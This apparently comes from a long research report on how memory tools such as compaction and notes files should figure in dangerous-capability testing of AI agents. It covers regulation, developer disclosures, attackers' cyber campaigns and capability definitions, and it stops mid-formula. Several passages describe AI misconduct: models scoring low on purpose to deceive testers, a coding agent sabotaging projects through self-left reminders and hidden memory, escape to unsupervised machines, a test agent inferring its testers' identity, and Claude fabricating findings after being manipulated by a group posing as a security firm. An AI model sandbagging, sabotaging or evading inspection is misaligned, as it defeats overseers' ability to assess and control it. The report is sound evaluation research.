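UK AISI cautions that a cap on the number of messages may never take effect if truncation keeps deleting old ones, so it suggests adding a token or time limit. When an agent has helpers, UK AISI has them all share one set of notes by default, though a tester can give each its own. On the same page, it warns that a to-do list adds work without benefit on simple tasks and that some models keep updating it excessively, much as METR saw with Opus 4.5.

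A sound choice of memory tools can also become outdated. In an early account of its approach, UK AISI says developments such as new agent frameworks, longer context windows and newly linked tools could justify testing a model again after its release. A much better memory system could justify retesting on the same grounds, even if the model itself had not changed.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has the most demanding written rule on elicitation. Its AI Act places duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 Code of Practice, describes one way to meet those duties.

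Under Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, companies that sign the Code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They have to minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by scoring low on purpose. The appendix gives examples of suitable methods, namely adapting test-time computation, rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and conducting fine-tuning and prompt engineering. It also sets two minimum standards:

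- **Misuse.** Testers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario.
- **Expected use.** They must at least match the context in which people will use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. This includes products that the company is planning or considering. It also includes known uses of similar models, unless the company can rule out a similar use of its own.

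Appendix 3.2 does not mention memory, but its list of methods is only illustrative, and compaction and notes fit naturally under scaffolding and tools. The chapter's introductory principles support this reading, since under them companies should consider the software into which others may integrate a model and the computing resources available when it runs, where these are reasonably foreseeable.

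Suppose a company sells a coding agent that summarises its history, but tests the underlying model on cyber tasks using an agent that stops when its context window fills. If the tasks are long enough to fill the window, the test does not match expected use. The company could more easily justify leaving out a notes tool that none of its customers use, if it had also considered what attackers could build.

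The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but it is harder to say what that means for memory. In the courier experiments described earlier, each of five models did best with a different memory system, so a company can't meet the standard by installing one well-regarded product. Trying several systems on development tasks would be a more convincing way to comply. The company could then leave a memory tool off if it lowered scores, although it might still need a separate test with the tool if customers were likely to use it.

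These demands apply to the full risk assessment a company carries out before putting a model on the market. The Code also calls for lighter evaluations at certain points during development, but these need not follow Appendix 3. A company may therefore run quick tests without memory while still training a model.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must meet its legal duties under the Act some other way. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate their risks, and the Commission issued the Code to help them comply, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models and recalling them, began a year later. Developers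 have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

A company can follow the Code without publishing its memory settings. It can show that its results are reproducible by, for example, sharing its elicitation techniques securely with the EU's AI Office. Regulators may therefore know much more than the public about how an agent handled its history. This is sensible for dangerous techniques but makes outside criticism difficult.

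### American and international guidance

The United States has guidance but no comparable rule. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary and voluntary guidance for evaluating language models and agents with automated benchmarks. NIST took comments until the end of March. In August it released another draft, on a general method for designing AI tests. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), organisations can adapt that method to many kinds of system, including agents. The method is too general to specify which memory tools a cyber tester should use.

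In its advice on cheating, NIST's CAISI recommends that each benchmark standardise what agents may and may not use, partly to make results more comparable and partly because clear limits help testers recognise cheating. For memory, this would mean deciding in advance whether an agent may keep notes or search stored material, and telling the agent what is allowed.

The most recent international document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers elicitation in more detail but places agent tests outside its scope because they raise extra questions, such as how to design the scaffold. For those tests it refers readers to NIST's draft and METR's protocol, among others. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The members also met in Seoul in 2026 and discussed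 open questions about evaluating agents, according to UK AISI (2026).

Still, the Network considers many of its practices suitable for agents. It advises evaluators to score every model's output the same way, but to vary how they prompt models when they want to find out what each can do. Testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it shows little about what the model could do with a better prompt. The same reasoning applies to a compaction method that a model handles badly.

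The Network also recommends dividing tasks into separate sets. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On a suite of 71 tasks, like UK AISI's, that would leave only 14 to 21 for the final score. The gain UK AISI found between 10 million and 50 million tokens, about 8 percent of tasks, would then be one or two tasks. The Network notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. Long cyber tasks are scarce, so a tester might do better to tune memory on another, similar suite and save the whole main suite for the final score.

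### What developers have disclosed

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold in these policies usually appears in its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation in 2025, using Appendix 3.2 as its standard. The table shows the three companies' entries that relate to memory and budgets.

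| Developer and model | Memory reported | Attempts and budgets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Automatic summaries and resets in CyberGym | Flexible token limits in cyber tests; five attempts in a virology test |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | None listed | 12 attempts on capture-the-flag and cyber range tasks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None listed | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in AI research tests |

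Only Anthropic's entry mentions compaction, and only for CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in real software. The comparison lists no notes, retrieval or carried-over memory for any of the three companies. Their agents may still have kept notes. Anthropic's cyber agents, for example, had a code editor and a terminal, which are enough to write a notes file.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI used scaffolding "where relevant" for GPT-5 but didn't specify in which evaluations, so readers can't tell whether a cyber run failed because of the model, a full context window or a small budget. Google's two settings for AI research tests both total about 32 hours, but one gives the agent 43 attempts of 45 minutes each and the other gives it fewer, longer attempts. Shorter attempts are less likely to fill the context window, and in METR's AI research tasks, more fresh starts kept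 raising the best score.

The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud). This is a much larger gap than an unreported memory setting, because readers can't judge whether a low score reflects limited capability or weak elicitation.

These entries describe 2025 models and are not a guide to the companies' current settings. The models and the products around them have since changed in ways that make the settings more important. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, "with the right tools and access". The finding therefore applies to the model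 together with its tools, and a test with poor tools might have missed this capability.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to rely on compaction, which summarizes earlier context, in long sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduces a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills. A test that gives Astra ordinary summaries therefore no longer matches how customers use the model in Codex. On 29 September, 26 days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The EU Code requires companies to consider planned products as well as existing ones, so an agent like this could affect what counts as adequate testing even before the agent goes on sale.

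Readers need to know the evaluation settings to interpret comparisons between models, including those in Anthropic's recent system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model's gains over its predecessor in long knowledge work and several kinds of agentic coding. A later card reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the cyber evaluations it covers, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The size of such a gap can depend on the token budget and the compaction method, since newer models gained more from long runs in UK AISI's tests. Expected use of Claude models also includes note-taking, because Anthropic offers customers a file-based memory tool and ready-made code for connecting it to their own storage.

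### One shared scaffold or the strongest one?

Many testers give every model the same simple agent. The test in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* used one agent with five tools for nine models from two developers. When the scaffold stays fixed, a higher score is more likely to come from a better model, and a trend over several years doesn't mix model progress with scaffold progress. Simple agents are also cheaper to run and easier to debug. METR's scoring code, for example, at first rejected some correct answers in the Claude Code and Codex runs because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

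Simple scaffolds are harder to dismiss because they don't clearly perform worse than complex ones. UK AISI recommends ReAct, a simple scaffold, as the baseline for more complex agents and says it is surprisingly hard to design one that beats it across varied tasks. METR's comparison with commercial agents supports the same conclusion.

A shared scaffold favors some models over others. If runs end when the context window fills, a model with a larger window gets more turns. If every agent uses compaction, a model trained to work from summaries has an advantage. In the CompactionRL experiments, turning compaction on raised some models' scores and lowered another's, so using the same setting for every model would have left at least one below its best score.

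The case for using the strongest scaffold is that a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what a capable attacker could do with it, and such an attacker has no reason to use a weak scaffold for the sake of comparable results. There is also evidence that tools matter more in cyber than METR's software-heavy results suggest. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the institute's finding that better access to tools through scaffolding consistently improves performance on its cyber evaluations.

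Nobody can show that a scaffold is the strongest possible, so testers have no clear point at which to stop looking for a better one. The best of several scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. Suppose five scaffolds each have an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks. If their results are independent, the best score will average about 63 percent, although every scaffold's true success rate is 50 percent. This is why METR and the International Network want testers to choose settings on one set of tasks and report scores on another.

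A strong scaffold seems better for deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold, because underestimating the model is the more dangerous mistake there. A fixed, simple agent is more useful for tracking progress. METR's procedure falls between the two, since it picks an agent from a short list for each model and then keeps that choice fixed for the final runs. This makes results somewhat less comparable across models. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so comparing the models' best time horizons also means comparing two different agents.

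## What memory could attackers and other users realistically provide?

The memory a tester should allow depends partly on who might misuse the model. UK AISI notes in its elicitation protocol that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, expertise in the relevant field and access to computing power. These differences suggest four kinds of user: a novice with a hosted product, a skilled criminal running open-source agents, a well-funded state team, and a developer running its own model internally. The developer is included, though it isn't an attacker, because some of the most serious scenarios concern what a model does inside the company that built it.

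The memory these users could give an agent differs less than it might seem. Popular products include compaction by default, and the best-documented state campaign kept its records in ordinary text files.

### Memory that comes with the agent

According to Salle and colleagues, six commercial and open-source agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode) mostly handle a nearly full context window by summarising its contents, typically at 90 to 95 percent full. Users don't need to know what a context window is to benefit from this, so even a novice may have more memory available than Inspect's standard test agent, which by default stops when its window fills.

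These agents can also keep notes, because they write files on the user's computer. Claude Code's project notes and file search give users a simple form of persistent memory and retrieval, and Codex has its own retrieval feature with GPT-6 Astra.

People who write their own agents have to do a little more. Anthropic offers summarisation and clearing of old tool outputs as services, but developers have to supply the storage for its memory tool. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that clearing old tool outputs improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29 percent, and a programmer can switch on this clearing without doing any research.

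Attackers do use the ready-made products. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 percent had misused Claude Code, so most of these attackers had compaction without building it themselves. The share may differ among attackers in general, because the sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to classify.

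Many of these users probably didn't need much memory. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and a script can often be finished in one session. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a network, where an agent has to keep track of what it has found. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, versus 46.8 for the whole sample. Memory therefore seems to matter most for a minority of attackers who are among the most worrying.

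### What attackers have kept between sessions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002) that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

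Claude kept structured text files throughout the campaign. They listed the services it had discovered, the credentials and data it had stolen, the techniques it had used and how far each attack had got. The group's own software also tracked the state of each attack and combined results from different sessions. These very simple forms of notes files and carried-over memory let an operation continue over several days without anyone reconstructing its progress, and let one operator hand it to another.

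Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a group that kept more extensive records. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage operation that targeted about 50 organisations, kept what Anthropic calls "persistent campaign memory". It saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each operation and standing instructions, so that every session began with the information gathered in earlier ones.

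GTG-10007's records also grew more useful over time. Findings from each round of reconnaissance went into a project memory and widened the next round. The group's research into software flaws also drew on a growing knowledge base, and one continuous workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, so this kind of memory evidently doesn't require a large team of experienced engineers.

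Influence operations used stored text mainly for consistency. Some operators reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and some kept shared lists of approved sources. People could then produce matching content without coordinating or even knowing about each other. Keeping standing instructions in a file also keeps them from being lost when the context is compacted.

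These cases show that attackers keep notes, but not how much the notes improve their results, because nobody has repeated the same intrusions without them. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and sees only how its own models are used. None of the cyber cases in the 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Since newer models gained more from long runs in UK AISI's tests, attackers may benefit more from the same simple files once they have stronger models.

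### What each kind of user could add

The table summarises what each user could plausibly have. The last column is partly inferred from the experiments in earlier sections.

| User | Built in | Available to download | Needs expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a hosted product | Compaction and ordinary files; project notes in some products | Attack frameworks that need little expertise | Checking that stored findings are true |
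| Skilled criminal with open-source agents | Compaction and ordinary files | Attack frameworks and open-weight models | Finding the memory system that suits a particular model |
| State team | The same as the criminal | The same as the criminal | Custom software to track many operations; further training of an open or stolen model |
| Developer running its own model | Its own agents and compaction services | Open-source agents | Training the model and its memory system together |

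Novices matter especially for chemical and biological risks, where developers' thresholds often concern people with only basic technical training. In cyber, the gap between what novices and criminals can do has narrowed. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX is open-source attack software that lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, most often cheap Chinese models.

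A skilled criminal can choose among several such frameworks. Anthropic describes public ones like PentAGI as reproducing much of the scaffolding from the 2025 espionage campaign. Software that takes an intrusion through several stages has to pass findings from one stage to the next, so it must store them, though the store could be as basic as a list. One French-speaking hacktivist who used this kind of framework breached at least 14 of 42 target organisations.

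No memory system in the courier experiments suited every model, so picking the best one would take the criminal more effort. A criminal who doesn't run experiments may end up with memory that works, but not as well as what a careful tester could provide.

A state team has the resources to run those experiments. GTG-1002 mostly used its custom work to connect existing tools rather than invent new ones, so its advantage in memory over a good criminal group was probably modest. A state team with a copy of a model's weights could also train the model to work from summaries, which improved scores in the CompactionRL experiments.

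The developer has all of these options before anyone else. It can design the model's training, compaction and notes together, and it doesn't have to evade anybody's monitoring. When the concern is that a model will speed up AI research inside the company, the fair comparison is with the best memory tools the company's researchers use.

Testers often aim for the stronger end of this range. For a July 2026 cyber evaluation, UK AISI switched off developers' safety filters and allowed internet access, to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. A novice using the public product would face those filters, so a high score in this setup is weaker evidence about novices than about people with an unfiltered copy of the model. But an agent with neither compaction nor notes has less memory than even the novice would have available, so it is a poor choice under the EU Code's rule that testers match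 the elicitation abilities of misuse actors.

### How soon attackers get a comparable open model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and connect it to any memory system. Once open models catch up with a closed model, attackers can therefore combine that level of capability with memory of their choice. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

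The estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 20-hour attack, where agents had 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in cyber.

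So both open models did relatively worse on the attack where memory should matter more. UK AISI can't tell whether they stalled because they lacked the cyber skills for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If the second explanation is right, a better scaffold could narrow the gap after release. The institute thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. GLM-5.2 was trained with compaction, so anyone who downloads it gets a model that already has some skill at working from summaries.

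The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open model that came soon after, outperformed GLM-5.2 and had safeguards that didn't block offensive cyber work. But the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the most recent frontier models.

UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how quickly open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. If the same lag applied to them, open equivalents would have been due between August and November. A developer testing a closed model should probably assume that attackers will have a similar model, without safeguards, within a year or so.

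### What limits attackers

Providers can detect misuse and ban accounts. GTG-1002 persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as a legitimate security company, but its sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days. Memory makes long operations possible, which gives providers more activity to detect. Guru and colleagues describe newer safeguards that block some prohibited requests in real time.

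However, a ban doesn't delete the attacker's notes. Text files on the attacker's own machine will work with a new account or another company's model. An encrypted summary like the one in OpenAI's compaction service would presumably be harder to move. Attackers can also hide behind other people's accounts. The hacktivist mentioned above operated for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Attackers who run an open-weight model on private computers have no provider that could ban them.

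Unreliable agents are a more persistent problem. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Stored notes could make this worse, because a false entry can mislead every later session until somebody corrects it. One criminal group in the 2026 report had its agents' findings retested before adding them to a running record. This precaution takes extra design and work.

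Current attack-agent frameworks are also easy to detect, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Better memory might help an agent avoid repeating a failed approach, but it won't make the agent stealthy if the framework was built for speed.

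Lack of expertise seems to limit attackers less than one might expect. Among the banned accounts, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other parts of the risk score. But the score measures how concerning an account's activity was, not whether its attacks succeeded, so the low correlation doesn't show that novices do as well as experts. Even in highly automated operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

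Cost limits attackers even less, and those with stolen API keys pay nothing. At the developers' listed prices, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### What works in their favour

A developer has to finish its main tests before releasing a model, but attackers can keep improving their tools for as long as they have access to it. In November 2025, Anthropic described the way GTG-1002 ran its attacks as the first of its kind. By September 2026, Anthropic had found attackers in every class it investigated using the same method. A scaffold that only a state group is known to have today could therefore be widely available within ten months.

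ARTEX spread much faster. Its developer released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions kept circulating. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate security testers. Evaluators testing a model in June could not have included ARTEX, but attackers could connect that model to it a few weeks later. In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

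The NCSC names five other frameworks and expects the tools in use to change. It says these frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and run cheaply at scale. "Learning" may only mean that an agent reads a failed attempt in its current history, not that it keeps lessons for the next target. The NCSC also says the tools these agents use give typical attackers no new capability. On this account, attackers mostly gain speed, persistence and lower costs.

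An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the $85 that one Opus run costs. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 97 percent. But if the model always gets stuck at the same step, 71 runs may do no better than one. On a real network, each failure could also alert the defenders.

Attackers can reduce that risk by moving on to other targets, which makes a record of past attempts valuable. One Russian-speaking criminal group found a method that worked against an AI company, then tried it on roughly 30 others in about four days, making small changes for each instead of starting from nothing. The group failed in its stated aim of getting access to an unreleased Claude model.

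Some attacks may be too short to need much memory. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. McFadyen and colleagues' estimate for command-line tasks, 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, implies about 6.6 million tokens in three. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn would process 8.5 million tokens in total before its history reached 130,000, so it could finish without summarizing its history. The actual figures for ARTEX could be quite different, especially if several agents work in parallel. But testers shouldn't assume that every serious attack is long, or that weak memory makes a model safe.

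### Why loss of control needs a different comparison

Testers assessing misuse ask what a person could add to the model. In loss-of-control scenarios, the model acts against the wishes of the people running it, and nobody builds it a better scaffold for that purpose, so the relevant memory is what the agent has where it is deployed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly treats sabotage as a separate threat model.

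Suppose a company's coding agent starts each session with an empty context window and a project notes file that staff regularly read. To sabotage a project over several weeks, the agent would have to leave itself reminders in that file, in the code or somewhere else it can write. Testing the agent with a private notes folder could overstate the danger. If the company instead runs agents continuously and gives them memory stores that nobody reads, a test that wipes the agent's memory after each run could badly understate the danger.

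Memory also affects the chance of catching the agent. A plain notes file may help it pursue a long plan, but staff can read the file, unlike an encrypted summary. The test should therefore reproduce both how much the agent can store and who can inspect it.

A list of official memory tools may not cover everything an agent can use as memory. In April 2026, UK AISI reported running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed-off test environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Deployed agents may likewise be able to piece together a history that nobody meant to give them, for example from logs and shared folders.

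A model that escaped to computers nobody supervises could install the same open-source agents and storage as a criminal, so the memory in its original deployment would no longer limit it. For scenarios inside the company, the developer can check what its agents can store, read and search, and repeat the test when that changes.

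## Is a memory tool elicitation, or a change to the system being tested?

Suppose an agent takes over a practice network when it has a notes file and fails when it doesn't. Two testers may agree on this result but disagree about whether the notes brought out an ability the model already had or gave it a new one, because "what the model can do" has several meanings.

### Three things a test can measure

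A test can measure the bare model, the model in a stated product, or what a given actor could reach with the model.

The bare model is hard to test by itself. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They treat everything around that function as a background condition of the test, including the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the rule for picking a token from the scores. The function can't attack a network without a scaffold, so a "bare model" score comes from the model in a minimal scaffold. Stopping the run when the context window fills is a design choice, just as writing a summary would be.

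A stated product is one complete configuration, with its own instructions, tools, memory and filters. Its limits can hide what the model could do elsewhere. In Harding and Sharadin's example, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text but can't use it in that deployment. A product that ends every session when the context window fills might similarly hide an ability. Its customers couldn't use the model for a 20-hour attack, but someone who stole the weights might be able to.

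An actor, meaning a particular person or group, could reach any configuration they have the money, time and skill to build, so what an actor could reach depends on the actor as well as the model. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model even if the model can't create malware.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, offers more precise terms for separating an AI system from its affordances. The system includes the model and "system parameters" such as standing prompts and retrieval databases. Affordances are the resources and opportunities its surroundings give it, such as internet access.

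- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with its current affordances in its current environment.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is.

GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, which makes the addition a reachable capability. In the same sense, an agent with a command line but no memory tool can reach note-taking, because it can write a file.

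Contextual capabilities correspond closely to the model in a stated product. Sharkey and colleagues' reachable capabilities are narrower than what an actor could reach, since the actor can also rewrite the prompts, fill a database or retrain the model. Absolute capabilities belong to a system with particular prompts and databases, so they are not the same as the bare model. A test can show that a behaviour is among a system's absolute capabilities but can't conclusively rule it out, since there is always another set of affordances to try.

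These definitions make memory hard to classify. The ability to save and open files is an affordance, so it doesn't change absolute capabilities. The contents of a retrieval database are a system parameter, and changing them can change absolute capabilities. A notes file is purely an affordance while it is empty, but it then fills with text that affects what the model does next.

Sharkey and colleagues say that a model that looks up its own earlier internal states is functionally similar to one with a much larger context window. An agent's own notes seem to be a cruder version of this, because they return text from the same run. It is more natural to think of them as extra working memory than as new knowledge.

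### The argument for including memory

The case for giving agents memory in a dangerous capability test has three premises:

1. The test should inform a decision about risk from relevant actors.
2. Those actors can add memory cheaply.
3. A memory that starts blank holds only what the model itself produced or found during the run.

If all three are true, blank memory gives the agent a tool that relevant actors would give it, without supplying any answers. A long test without that tool may then under-elicit the agent's capabilities.

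People use scores to compare models as well as to make decisions about risk, and memory makes these comparisons harder to interpret. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that readers treat the same kind of score as a property of the model when they compare papers, of the benchmark when they track the field, and of the agent when they decide on deployment. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standardised scaffold and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites an experiment in which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.4 points from the choice of model. If memory had effects that large, a regulator comparing two companies' models could mistake one company's better-engineered memory tool for a better model.

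Other evidence suggests smaller effects. On its own tasks, METR found no advantage for Claude Code with the same model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that swapping the scaffold on a set of hard coding tasks changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes, and that rerunning the same scaffold changed just as many. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the gains from complex scaffolds generally shrank as models got stronger. These comparisons all change many parts of the scaffold at once, so they don't show how much memory contributes.

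Even large effects from memory would justify only an extra score with a shared scaffold, because the developer can withhold the model or add safeguards but can't stop attackers from using notes files. The release decision depends on how much more people could do with this model than with those they already have. If an older, freely available model does just as well with the same memory, releasing the new one adds little risk, and a tester can find this out only by giving both models memory.

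An attacker who can easily add memory may not be able to add good memory. All four kinds of user in the previous section can use compaction and ordinary files, but finding the memory system that suits a particular model takes experiments. A tester who tries 20 memory systems and reports the best score has partly measured their own skill, which most attackers lack. This objection seems right, so the argument that memory is easy to add supports ordinary summaries and an empty notes file for nearly every threat model, but it supports a carefully tuned memory system only where the actor could plausibly do the tuning.

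The tuning may be getting easier, because an attacker can ask a strong model to do it. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The builder model received instructions, sample code and 195 practice questions with answers, and it could revise its scaffold any number of times. The researchers then tested the scaffolds on 3,900 questions about what characters in short scenarios believe or want. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 without any change to its weights.

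These questions were short, and most of the gain came from moving reasoning into ordinary code and enforcing the answer format, so we can learn little about memory from the result. AUTOMEM is more relevant because Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned a weaker model's memory files, though it also added hints about the games.

A blank file adds no information, but it does add capacity. The objection is that limited memory is a real property of the model. The maximum input length is part of how the developer built and trained it, so a model that can't fit a 20-hour attack in its context window has a real limitation. Zhou and colleagues' view that external aids change the task gives this objection some support. An agent with notes only has to recognise the right password in a file, which is easier than keeping track of it through 300 turns of history.

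Limited memory is a real property of the model, but it matters to the risk only if it stops the attack. An attacker can also make the task easier by giving the agent a notes file, and the victim is harmed just as much if the model needed help remembering. Zhou and colleagues call the boundary between agent and environment "a design choice with real performance consequences".

A notes file also leaves the context window the same size, so the agent still has to choose what to save, find it again and notice if it is out of date. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents that could take notes still failed to save much of what they needed. A model that manages information badly will therefore tend to score lower even with memory. If every run ends when the window fills, the test can't distinguish that model from one that manages information well.

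Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" when the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but might fail to do so in a badly lit room, which wouldn't show that he lacks the skill. A model that fails only because it lacks storage may therefore still have the ability.

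One could object that a small context window is more like Kevin having poor eyesight than like a dark room. Kevin should be allowed glasses if the test is whether he could do the job at an auction house, but not if it is a test of his eyes. The objection is therefore a good reason to leave memory tools out of a test of the bare model, but it mostly fails for a test of what an actor could achieve with the model.

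Blank memory also comes with human advice about how to work. Anthropic's instruction to save progress and its standard list of what to summarise both reflect an engineer's view of good working habits. This seems harmless as long as the advice is the same for every task, and attackers who use the same products get it too.

### METR's three classes of failure

Agents still fail when they have memory, and the tester has to decide which failures count. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three classes. The table gives METR's criteria and some of its examples involving memory.

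| Class | How to recognise it | What the evaluator does | Memory example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A little training, scaffold work or bug-fixing removes it, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | Fixes it and reruns the task, patches the run and continues, or counts the run as a success | A bug cuts off the task instructions |
| Real | It has no obvious fix, and more elicitation may or may not help | Tries to reduce it on practice tasks, then lets remaining failures stand | The agent can't compress what it needs on a long task into its context window |
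| Tradeoff | It has an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause problems on others | Treats it as spurious, or works on it with practice tasks and lets the rest stand | A summary is too terse and omits something important, or is so long that the window fills |

METR classes an overly terse summary as a tradeoff because the obvious fix, asking for longer summaries, uses up space that other tasks need. It classes difficulty compressing information as a real failure because no summary length is clearly right. The two can look identical in a transcript, since in both cases the agent lacks a fact it once had. METR acknowledged that it hadn't confirmed by experiment that its classes are natural groups.

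METR's "real" failures included those caused by poor scaffolding if the ideal tools would take a lot of work to create or identify. Such a failure can therefore become "spurious" when somebody releases a better tool, even if the model hasn't changed.

Some of METR's remedies also work poorly for memory failures. Counting a run as a success makes sense if the agent found the flag and a bug rejected it, but not if the context window filled halfway through an attack, because nobody knows how the rest would have gone. Patching is also risky, because a tester who types in a password that a summary left out shows the agent which detail matters. It is safer to change the summary settings for all tasks and run them again.

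### Does the classification fit models trained to summarise?

In 2024, METR reasonably treated context compression as a problem without an obvious fix. Developers have since started training models to compress their own context. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. If a run with such a model fails because the tester left compaction off, the failure is spurious, because the tester can fix it by turning on a setting that works on nearly any task.

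Research on small open models shows how far training can go. *RECAP* trains a model on the principle that a good summary should leave its behaviour unchanged. Let *h* be the full history, *c* the shortened context that replaces it, and *s* everything that has happened since the summary. At each token the agent writes afterwards, the method compares the model's probabilities for the next token given *c* with its probabilities given *h*. The total difference is

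*D* = Σ KL( π(· | *c*, *s*) ‖ π(· | *h*, *s*) ),

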